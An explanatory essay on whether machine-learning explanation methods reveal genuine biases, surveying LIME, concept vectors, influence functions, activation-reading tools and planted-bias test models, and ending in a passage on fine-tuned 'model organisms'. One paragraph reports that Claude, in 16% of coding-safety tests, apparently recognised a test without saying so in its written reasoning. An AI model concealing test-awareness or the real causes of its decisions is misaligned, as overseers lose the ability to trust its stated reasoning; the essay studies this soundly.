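# Do explanation methods reveal real biases? How to test them and measure their value to practitioners

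## What explanation methods are and who uses them

An explanation method is a procedure that describes what drives a machine learning model's output, often for one particular input. Expert systems of the 1970s could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Instead of such rules, a neural network has millions or billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody can simply read the reason for an output off these weights.

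One use of explanations is to find bias, which here means a systematic shift in a model's decisions caused by some attribute of the input. Such a shift is not necessarily wrong. For example, a lender may want income, but not age, to affect its decisions. One troublesome kind of bias comes from a spurious signal, an attribute that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

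### The wolf and husky demonstration

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced a method called LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and gave a well-known demonstration of an explanation exposing a bias. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

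To explain an image classifier's output, LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them, and records the classifier's output on each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily and allowing only a few patches nonzero weights. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g approximates the classifier f in the neighbourhood π of the photograph, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The explanation is the set of patches with the largest positive weights, which were patches of snow for a husky that the classifier had mistaken for a wolf.

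The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw the classifier's predictions for ten photographs, without explanations. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations. The number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

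The predictions alone served as the baseline, a simpler way to find the same bias, and the uplift from the explanations was 13 additional students. That is a large effect for such a small study, but the design limits what it shows. The researchers tested only one bias, which they had chosen, and they also chose the photographs, including the two misclassified ones that revealed it. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the gain may come from the second look. The students also never saw a sound classifier, so the study could not measure false alarms, where an explanation points to a bias that the model does not have.

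The examples a practitioner chooses to explain can affect whether they find a model's fault. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. A model trained on the rest did no better than chance on test sentences with that word. Such sentences made up less than 3.3% of the data, so a practitioner who picked explanations at random would rarely see one that showed the fault.

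### The main families of explanation

LIME is a feature attribution method, which means it scores each part of the input, such as each word in a text, for its influence on the output. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. They found high scores for "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Nobody had planted this signal, and many researchers had published classifiers for the same task that would not generalise. Other feature attribution methods include saliency maps, which mark the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, and Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

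A single pixel or word often means little, so concept-based explanations score something a person would name, such as stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed TCAV, which starts with two sets of pictures, one of striped things and one of random things. It feeds both sets through the network and collects the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations, which gives a direction in activation space that represents "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". Because any set of pictures yields some direction, the researchers repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discarded concepts whose scores did not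 differ reliably from 0.5.

Stripes did matter for zebras, and *FastCAV* (2025) repeats this result with a faster calculation. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image network, but somebody had to think of testing for that concept. Later methods look for concepts automatically, which matters for finding biases that nobody suspected.

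Training-example ranking aims to find the training examples that most influenced an output. Deleting each example in turn and retraining the model would measure this influence directly, but it is far too slow. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated it without retraining. Their formula for how extra weight on a training example z would change the error on a test case t is −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). The gradients ∇L describe how the error on each example changes with the model's parameters, and the matrix H describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrain those parameters.

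In one experiment, Koh and Liang used records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next examples on the list. The usual simple check, reading the model's coefficients, had failed because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child.

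A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to change for the output to change. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank customer with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The method searches for the input closest to the original that gets a different decision. If that input differs only in the applicant's sex, the practitioner has direct evidence of a bias. However, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that a complex model might refuse the loan at an income above £45,000. Most people would assume that a higher income would also secure the loan, so these explanations can mislead them.

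Activation-reading tools turn a language model's internal activity into words or named features. One kind, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes one trained on a news article classifier, with 6,144 features, eight of them active for each word or word fragment. One feature responded to sports statistics, and the classifier correctly labeled most articles that activated it as sports. The paper's tool can rank features by the classifier's error rate on the articles that activate them, so users can start with the features where it makes the most errors.

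Other tools give explanations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together, one to describe an activation in text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, these descriptions helped its researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages. However, the descriptions sometimes contain details that are not in the text the model was reading.

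The easiest explanation of a language model's output to get is the reasoning the model writes, either before its answer or when a user asks for reasons. A model that screens job applications might write that it rejected a candidate for lack of experience. This may be accurate, or the candidate's name may have changed the decision without appearing in the reasoning. Anthropic found a similar omission when it tested whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code. In 16% of cases, descriptions of the model's activations showed signs that it was treating the situation as a test, but it never mentioned this in its written reasoning. This comparison relies on the descriptions being accurate, and they can be wrong.

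LIME, many counterfactual methods and stated reasoning need only black-box access, which means being able to submit inputs and see outputs. Concept directions and activation-reading tools need white-box access, which means being able to see the model's internal workings. Training-example ranking needs both white-box access and the training data.

### Practitioners and their decisions

The main users of explanation methods have been practitioners, the people who train, check or deploy models and can change or withhold them. Public debate about explanations often focuses instead on the people affected by decisions, such as refused borrowers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. They found that most explanations went to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug and audit models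 before release. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of news recommendation engineers, still cites that finding, along with one by Kaur and colleagues that data scientists often over-trust and misuse explanation tools.

An explanation can change several decisions, including whether to deploy a model and whether to retrain or redesign it. At some lenders in Bhatt and colleagues' study, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values before launch to check that a credit model used the features a human would use. A company that analysed video of drivers found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. One of its remedies for such problems was to train a separate model for each important facial sign and combine them in a simple final model.

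Practitioners may also repair the data. In *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases* (2020), Law, Du and colleagues interviewed 11 people who trained models at one large technology company. Nine wanted tools that would trace a bias to its cause in the training data. Some hoped to rebalance the data, and others needed to answer colleagues who asked why a model did badly on certain groups. Often, though, the right response to an explanation is to investigate further. Some of the five doctoral students who tried Kerrigan and colleagues' tool found features with high error rates but could not tell from the snippets on screen whether the model or the labels were wrong.

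A practitioner who already suspects that an attribute biases a model may not need an explanation, because they can change that attribute, keep the rest of the input fixed and see whether the output changes. Biases that nobody suspects are harder to find. One of Law and colleagues' interviewees said of them, "Typically, we just don't know." Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) base their general case for explanations on the same difficulty in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that nobody can list in advance every way a model might discriminate or fail, so nobody can test for all of them, but an explanation may reveal one that was missed.

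### What makes an explanation good

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is faithful, convincing, or useful for a task. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and a plausible explanation as one that people find convincing. It warns against confusing the two. A judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

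It is easy to produce a convincing explanation. Kim and colleagues showed 50 online workers saliency maps for networks trained on pictures with captions written into them. The workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network in 52% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Tools that answer in fluent sentences may add to the problem. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) notes that these answers don't indicate how certain the oracles are.

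An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to distrust the model and would make better decisions, although the highlighting reveals nothing about how the model works. The system would not help a practitioner find a bias, because that requires knowing which attribute is responsible. Even when a method does help find a bias in one model, that does not prove the method is faithful. A method that highlighted the background of every photograph would have led the students to the snow, but it would also have raised a false alarm about any classifier that ignored the background.

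Jacovi and Goldberg ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, rather than requiring perfect faithfulness, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. These measures would show whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by their distance from actual use:

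- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users to work on the real task, for instance engineers auditing a model that they are about to release. It gives the most direct evidence and costs the most.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task, so that students or online workers can take part. The wolf and husky study fits here, and *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a short survey, likewise uses an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues to illustrate this level.
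- Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal proxy. Ribeiro and colleagues did this too, with models that used at most ten features for any input, and LIME recovered over 90% of those features on average.

The proxy is easy to run and repeat, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure involved. A high recovery rate is evidence of faithfulness, but it doesn't show whether anyone looking at the explanations would notice a bias or act on it.

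Practitioners therefore need to know when an explanation lets them find a real bias that they would otherwise have missed. A bias is real here only if the model relies on the attribute, and an association in the training data does not establish that it does. Judging what they would have missed requires a fair comparison with what people notice without explanations, since 12 of the 27 students had already named the snow before they saw any.

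## Deciding what counts as revealing a genuine bias

An engineer receives a trained model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and must decide whether a hospital can use it. She does not know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use this imagined case to ask whether an explanation method would alert her. For an explanation to do her any good, five things have to hold:

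1. The training data contain the association. X-rays with the tag show arthritic knees more often than X-rays without it.
2. The model relies on the tag, which means that its output changes when the tag alone changes.
3. The explanation reflects this reliance, for instance by highlighting the tag.
4. The engineer notices the tag in the explanation and understands that it is driving the output.
5. She acts rightly, for instance by withholding the model or retraining it on images without tags.

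A failure at any of these steps can leave the hospital with a faulty model, but most tests of explanation methods check only one or two of them. Researchers who build a test model establish that the data contain a bias and that the model relies on it. They can then score explanations against that known bias to check whether the explanations reflect the model's reliance on it. User studies examine whether people notice the bias and, less often, what they do about it.

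Helping people notice a bias does not guarantee that they will judge the model unfit for use. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that pilot participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. They were not necessarily wrong, because some biases are harmless.

### Systematic shifts and unfair ones

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, use "bias" descriptively to mean a systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair or discriminatory. In their tests on loan applications, two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written applications more often than informal ones, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. A lender might take formal writing as a sign of care, or might object that rewarding it favours applicants with more schooling. Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgment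 to whoever uses their method.

Adebayo and colleagues write that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. A radiologist knows that a hospital tag has no bearing on the age of a child's bones. No statistic computed from the images could establish this, because the tag may predict the label very well in them.

A model can also treat groups unequally without relying on the attribute people worry about. Suppose a lender's model never receives an applicant's ethnicity but gives great weight to postcodes, and ethnic groups live in different districts. Changing the ethnicity on an application would have no effect, while changing the postcode would. A practitioner who tested only for ethnicity would correctly conclude that the model does not rely on it, but would miss that the use of postcodes produces the unequal treatment.

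### Bias in the data and reliance by the model

Counting how often an attribute goes with a label in the training data is not enough to determine what a model will learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how well it predicts the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. For example, large patches of background may be more available to an image classifier than a small animal in front of them.

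To separate a feature's reliability from its availability, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data with two features. The "core" feature gave the right label 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature was less reliable, but they magnified it in the input to make it more available. When they magnified it enough, neural networks could come to rely more on the shortcut than on the core feature. Networks without nonlinear steps showed little of this bias, one nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, a standard image network likewise relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the class better.

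Hermann and colleagues subtracted the best possible classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's and studied the excess. They did not count all use of the shortcut as a fault, because their two features were correlated and even the best possible classifier would give the shortcut some weight. A practitioner rarely knows what that classifier would do, so usually has to measure the network's total reliance and judge whether it is acceptable.

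A model can also rely on an attribute that has no association with the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe one such kind of attribute, suppressor variables, which help a model to interpret another attribute that does predict the label. One of their examples is age in a model that predicts disease from blood pressure. Suppose that the disease is equally common at all ages and depends on how far a patient's blood pressure exceeds the usual level for their age, which is 120 at age 30 and 140 at age 70 (the figures are invented). A good model would give the same risk score to a 30-year-old with a reading of 135 and a 70-year-old with a reading of 155, because both are 15 above the usual level. Changing only the older patient's recorded age to 30 would increase the excess to 35 and raise the risk score. The model relies on age, yet it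 does not score older patients higher or lower on average.

In the simplest mathematical case, a model observes two features, x₁ = y − x₂ and x₂, where y is the label and x₂ is unrelated to y. The best linear model computes x₁ + x₂, which equals y exactly. It gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, although its output is statistically independent of x₂.

Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations can all assign importance to suppressors. An explanation that does this can still pass a common test of faithfulness, which removes the attribute marked as important and checks whether the model's accuracy falls. Removing a suppressor does lower accuracy. A faithful explanation of a hiring model might therefore highlight sex when the model uses sex only to cancel an irrelevant difference in some other attribute.

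This is a serious objection to treating an explanation as evidence about the data or as proof of discrimination. It is weaker when the aim is to find what a model relies on, because the blood pressure model does respond to age and a practitioner may well want to know that. But the practitioner might then delete age from the model, which would make its predictions worse and give risk scores that are too high to patients whose usual blood pressure is high because of their age.

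### Measuring reliance with the Two4Two animals

Sixt and colleagues measured how much a trained network relied on biases they had put into its data. Their pictures came from software that Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt introduced in *Two4Two* (2021) because researchers can't control enough of what varies between photographs. For instance, to know whether a model uses the background, researchers must be able to change only the background.

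The software draws two kinds of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The position of one pair of legs is set on a scale from 0 to 1, and the legs sit further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally likely, so leg position doesn't help tell them apart, which encourages a network to use other attributes.

Colour and block shape were also biased. Within the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped to classify animals whose legs did not show which kind they were. Outside that range, the colours gradually evened out. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies had mostly round ones, but every shape was equally common in the ambiguous range, so shape added nothing to what the legs already showed. The colour bias was harder to see because the colours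 were more evenly spread over the whole set of pictures. Somebody who inspected only the training data would probably have worried more about shape.

Sixt and colleagues trained a network that classified 96.7% of test pictures correctly. They then changed one attribute of a picture at a time and recorded how often the prediction flipped from one animal to the other and how far the network's raw score moved. They also fitted a straight line relating the change in each attribute to the change in the score. R² is the share of the variation in the score changes that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

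| Attribute changed | Role in the training data | Predictions flipped | Median change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Defines the animal | 41.68% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Colour | Biased, informative when the legs are ambiguous | 7.08% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | Biased, adds nothing to the legs | 3.92% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | Unrelated to the animal | 3.64% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
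| Background colour | Unrelated to the animal | 2.64% | 0.523 | 0.006 |

The network relied more on colour than on shape, contrary to what one would expect from looking at the data. It also relied somewhat on shape, although shape provided no additional information.

Counting flipped predictions alone would be a poor way to identify these biases. Bending the animal's body flipped almost as many predictions as changing the shape of its blocks, and it moved the score slightly more. Almost any change to a picture shifts a network's score a little, which can flip predictions close to the decision boundary. But the amount of bending did not predict whether the score would rise or fall (R² was zero), whereas rounder blocks tended to push it in one direction. A bias is a systematic shift, so a measure of reliance must account for the direction of changes as well as their frequency.

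R² has a weakness too, because it can miss a real and systematic preference. If a network favoured animals of middling colour over both red and blue ones, a straight line would fit badly and R² could be close to zero. There is also no natural point at which an attribute starts to matter. When Sixt and colleagues later asked people which attributes were relevant to the network, they made the reasonable choice to count "background" as a wrong answer, although changing the background flipped one prediction in 38.

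Language models need the same care, since their answers vary even when nothing relevant has changed. For *BiAxisBias* (2026), Gan, Dong and Li asked eight language models whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, wording each question five ways with the same meaning. The answer changed with the wording in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. On a subset, answers varied in 10.5% of cases across three different wordings and in 6.3% across three identical requests. A practitioner who changes a name in a prompt and sees 6% of the answers flip may therefore be seeing only the variation that occurs when the same prompt is repeated.

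### Two tests of reliance

Adebayo and colleagues use a "spurious score" to measure how much a model relies on a signal, such as a hospital tag, that predicts one particular class. They take inputs that lack the signal and that the model does not assign to that class, add the signal to each, and calculate the fraction that the model now assigns to the class. In symbols, the score is P(f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j), where f(x) is the class the model predicts for input x, c is the signal, and j is the class associated with the signal. If adding a tag to 200 X-rays of older children made the model classify 180 of them as "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9.

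They call a model "spurious" if its score for one of their signals is above 0.85. A "normal" model must score below 0.1 for every class and for all three signals they tested (a tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background). These cut-offs give researchers clear cases to compare, since an explanation ought to reveal the signal in a spurious model and not in a normal one, but they exclude the models in between. An explanation method that exposes a signal strong enough to control 85% of predictions may still miss one that changes a few decisions in a hundred.

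For weaker biases, researchers can use pairs of inputs that differ in a single attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues did this in their automated search for biases that language models leave out of their stated reasoning. They gave the model two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it. Only the discordant pairs, where the decision changes, provide evidence of a shift. If the attribute has no systematic effect, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other.

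McNemar's test (1947) measures how far the discordant pairs depart from an even split. Let b be the number of applications the model approves only with the attribute, and c the number it approves only without it. The statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and the effect size is (b − c) divided by the number of pairs.

In an invented example with 1,000 pairs of loan applications, the model approves 60 applicants only when the application mentions that they are married, and 30 only when it does not. The effect is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points in favour of married applicants. The test statistic is (60 − 30)²/(60 + 30) = 10. If marriage made no difference, the probability (p) of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0016, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

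Suppose that marriage was one of 40 attributes the practitioner tested. At a threshold of 0.05, about two of the 40 would pass by chance even if none of them mattered. The Bonferroni correction, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and the result for marriage no longer passes. With 2,000 pairs and the same rates, the counts would be 120 and 60, the statistic would double to 20, and p would fall below 0.00001, which passes. The model's preference for married applicants is the same in both cases, so a bias that fails the test may be real but too small to detect with that sample.

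Noise matters as well. If 260 decisions had changed in favour of married applicants and 230 against them, the effect would still be 3 points, but the statistic would be only 1.8. An imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

The two measures can disagree about the same model. Suppose the model in the example rejects 700 of the 1,000 applications when they do not mention marriage. Mentioning marriage turns 60 of those rejections into approvals, so the spurious score is 60/700, or about 0.09. The model would count as normal under Adebayo and colleagues' cut-off, although with enough data McNemar's test would show a clear bias. Arcuschin and colleagues found a small shift like this in Claude Sonnet 4, which approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, with p below one in a million over 2,500 applications.

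Both measures depend on changing one attribute and nothing else. This is easy with a tag on an X-ray but hard with text, where a new first name may suggest a different age, class and ethnicity as well as a different sex. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model write their edits. A second check discarded 42% of the candidate attributes because the edits also changed something else, but some faulty edits probably got through.

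### Ten audits of the same models

A paired test measures one attribute, on one set of inputs, with one kind of response. If the result described the model in general, other tests for the same bias should give similar results. To check this, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, rebuilt ten audit tools and applied them all to the same ten language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Every tool tested for gender bias related to occupations, but the tasks differed. In some, the model had to describe an imaginary worker or work out whom a pronoun referred to, and in one it had to choose between two equally qualified candidates.

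Eight of the ten tools detected bias. The other two used questions about stereotypes that were so direct that the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. But the eight tools' rankings of the models by bias did not agree. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.07, while random rankings would average 0.12 (p = 0.83). This comparison covers nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between the job candidates.

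One possible reason is that the models were too similar to rank. Guey and colleagues checked this by adding six older or smaller models. Some tools then became more consistent, meaning that two halves of a tool's questions ranked the models more alike. Consistency rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for the tool based on imaginary workers. But different tools still agreed with each other only at chance level, even among the six weaker models alone.

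The tools also gave conflicting results about which sex the models favoured. On a scale where positive scores mean a tilt towards men or towards the stereotype, the descriptions of imaginary workers scored +0.57 and the pronoun test +0.27, but the forced choice between candidates scored −0.37, a tilt towards women. Guey and colleagues found a similar split when they repeated the study for social class. The models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, but their descriptions of imaginary people still leaned mildly towards the stereotype. For age, the tools' rankings agreed more than chance would predict, but the agreement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out tools that barely distinguished between the models.

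The study is too small to show that the tools have nothing in common. With nine models and eight tools, W had to exceed 0.23 to be significant, so the study could have missed weak agreement. Each tool had only 12 to 40 questions, and the researchers used their own versions of the tools instead of the original code.

Larger comparisons support the same conclusion, however. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that rankings on different bias benchmarks often had little or no correlation. A model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark resembled its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark more than its rank for gender bias on another. Gan and colleagues put the same 200 statements into four task formats and found that the format changed which model ranked higher in 9 of the 28 pairs.

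Some of these benchmarks may be measuring something other than bias. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be applying a stereotype, or it may be reasoning badly. Desai and colleagues add that weak correlations do not prove that the benchmarks are bad, since bias may consist of several things that vary separately.

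Guey and colleagues favour a similar reading of their results, and the split in direction supports it. A model may describe engineers as men when it writes freely, yet pick the woman when it has to choose between a man and a woman who are both engineers. Both tendencies are genuine, and neither is the model's "real" attitude to gender, so it makes little sense to call a bias genuine without saying how it was measured. A claim about bias can be true or false only if it specifies the model, the attribute, the kind of input, the kind of response, and the direction and size of the shift.

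A test of an explanation has to measure the specific bias that the explanation indicates. If an explanation indicates that a model favours women in hiring, the right test is a set of paired job applications, because a general bias score could neither confirm nor refute it. The test should also use many different prompts. With 200 responses per model, Gan and colleagues found that the result from a single prompt template differed from the average over all 360 of their templates by 10.6 percentage points. Spreading the same number of responses randomly across all the templates cut the error to 1.9 points. An image classifier that only assigns a class is easier to check because it gives just one kind of response.

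### Criteria for a revelation

An explanation reveals a genuine bias to a practitioner if what they learn from it meets five criteria:

- It is true. Changing the attribute alone shifts the model's outputs in a consistent direction, by more than repeating or rewording the input would. The method must also not raise false alarms about the same attribute in models that ignore it.
- It is specific. The practitioner can name the attribute and the output that it favours. A heat map that lights up a whole Two4Two animal does not meet this standard, because the cause could be the colour, the block shape or the legs.
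- The practitioner finds it without a hint. Adebayo and colleagues' engineer does not know that hospital tags are a problem. If somebody told her, she could simply test the tags herself.
- It goes beyond the baseline. Sixt and colleagues point out that Twitter's own users discovered that its image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over people of colour, simply by looking at what it did to their pictures. An explanation that led to the same discovery, with no saving of time or effort, would have added nothing.
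- It is useful for a repair. The engineer can remove the tags and retrain the model. With the blood pressure model, knowing only that age matters could lead a practitioner to delete it and do harm, so a useful explanation would also have to show what the model uses age for.

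## Building test models whose biases are known

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses a hypothetical cancer detector to explain why ordinary data make a poor test of an explanation method. The detector is trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre, and the cancer centre's images carry a small timestamp. If the explanations never highlight the timestamp, either the model ignores it or the method missed it. Erasing the timestamp would show which, but only someone who already knew about it could do that, so there is no way to count how often a method misses unknown biases.

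Researchers have tried to get around this with indirect tests. One checks whether an explanation highlights what a doctor would look at, but a model may reach the same diagnosis from the timestamp. Another, described earlier, removes the highlighted part and checks whether the prediction changes. This fails when either of two features is enough to produce the prediction. If a model predicts cancer whenever it detects a tumour or a timestamp, and an image contains both, deleting only the timestamp doesn't change the prediction, so the test would wrongly count the timestamp as irrelevant.

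The alternative is to plant a bias in a model on purpose, so that the tester knows the right answer in advance.

### Adding a signal to one class

Adebayo and colleagues built their biased image classifiers in five steps:

1. They chose a signal and a class to go with it. One signal was "MGH", a hospital's tag, which they paired with the pre-puberty class in a set of hand X-rays sorted by bone age. The others were a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background.
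2. They added the signal to the training images of that class and left the other classes alone.
3. They trained a network on the altered images in the usual way, by minimising its total error on the labels.
4. They confirmed that the network relied on the signal, using the spurious score described earlier.
5. They obtained a clean twin, a model for the same task that did not respond to any of the three signals.

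The fourth step is necessary because the network could learn to read the bones and ignore the tag.

Testers can use the clean twin to count false alarms. They can also explain the biased model's outputs for images without the tag. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may have only such images, so something in their explanations needs to look wrong to alert her to the bias.

The choice of signal also affects how easily people can recognise a bias from a saliency map. A tag occupies a few known pixels, so it is clear what the map should highlight. A blurred background is harder to recognise, because someone who sees the background correctly highlighted may not realise that the model is using its sharpness.

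This procedure leaves some doubt about which explanation is correct. A high spurious score shows that the tag can override the bones, but not that the model ignores the bones. In a tagged X-ray of a young child, both point to the same class. Adebayo and colleagues define the correct explanation as one that highlights only the spurious signal, so a method could score lower for highlighting bones that the model does use.

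### Making the signal indispensable

Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this problem with an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. The dataset's makers had argued that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these pictures could classify them accurately from the background alone, from the animal alone, or from both.

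Their solution is to weaken everything else that predicts the label. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and switch it otherwise. They then add the signal according to the new label, for instance by putting a watermark on every image whose new label is positive. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). If r is 0.5, the labels are random, and no model can be expected to beat 50% without the watermark.

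A model could still exceed the limit by luck on a small test set. With 200 test images and r = 0.5, a model that ignored the watermark would get 120 or more right about three times in a thousand, but it would practically never reach 190. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species with random labels, using watermarks, blurring, and changes to brightness, colour or individual pixels as signals. Seventy exceeded 95% accuracy, so they must have relied on the signal almost entirely. The other thirty did not, so testers need to confirm that a model relies on the signal before they score any explanations.

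A model can also use the absence of a signal. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. An explanation that highlights the empty top edge would then be correct, so Zhou and colleagues define the right answer to include every region where any version of the signal could appear.

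When r is above 0.5, the original image also helps to predict the label, and the right answer becomes a range. Zhou and colleagues derive this range with Shapley values, which divide the credit for the model's accuracy between the signal and the rest of the image. A perfect classifier has an accuracy of 0.5 with no information and 1 with the signal, whether or not it also has the rest of the image. With only the rest of the image, its accuracy is at most r. The signal therefore adds 0.5 to the accuracy when it is added first and at least 1 − r when it is added second, which averages to at least (1.5 − r)/2. The total gain is 0.5, so the signal's share is at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.8, for example, an explanation should give the signal at least 70% of the credit.

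The method works for text as well. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were decoys that carried no information about the label. An explanation that highlighted the decoys would identify the right kind of word but in the wrong half of the review.

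This certainty makes the test less realistic. A model trained on random labels has nothing to learn except the signal, whereas a real detector would combine a timestamp with genuine signs of disease. Adebayo and colleagues' models are closer to a real detector, but it is less certain what a correct explanation of them should highlight. Zhou and colleagues recommend using their construction before analysing a real model. Developers would train a model that must use a known feature and check that their chosen explanation method highlights it.

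### Planting a bias in a language model

Altering the original training data is rarely practical for a large language model, because retraining costs too much and most developers keep the data private. Researchers usually fine-tune a finished model instead, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Researchers call the result a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice. They commonly use three kinds of examples:

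- Demonstrations are conversations in which the model's replies show the desired behaviour.
- Synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, describe the behaviour or treat a false claim as common knowledge.
- Preference pairs contain two answers to the same prompt, only one of which shows the behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of that answer relative to the other.

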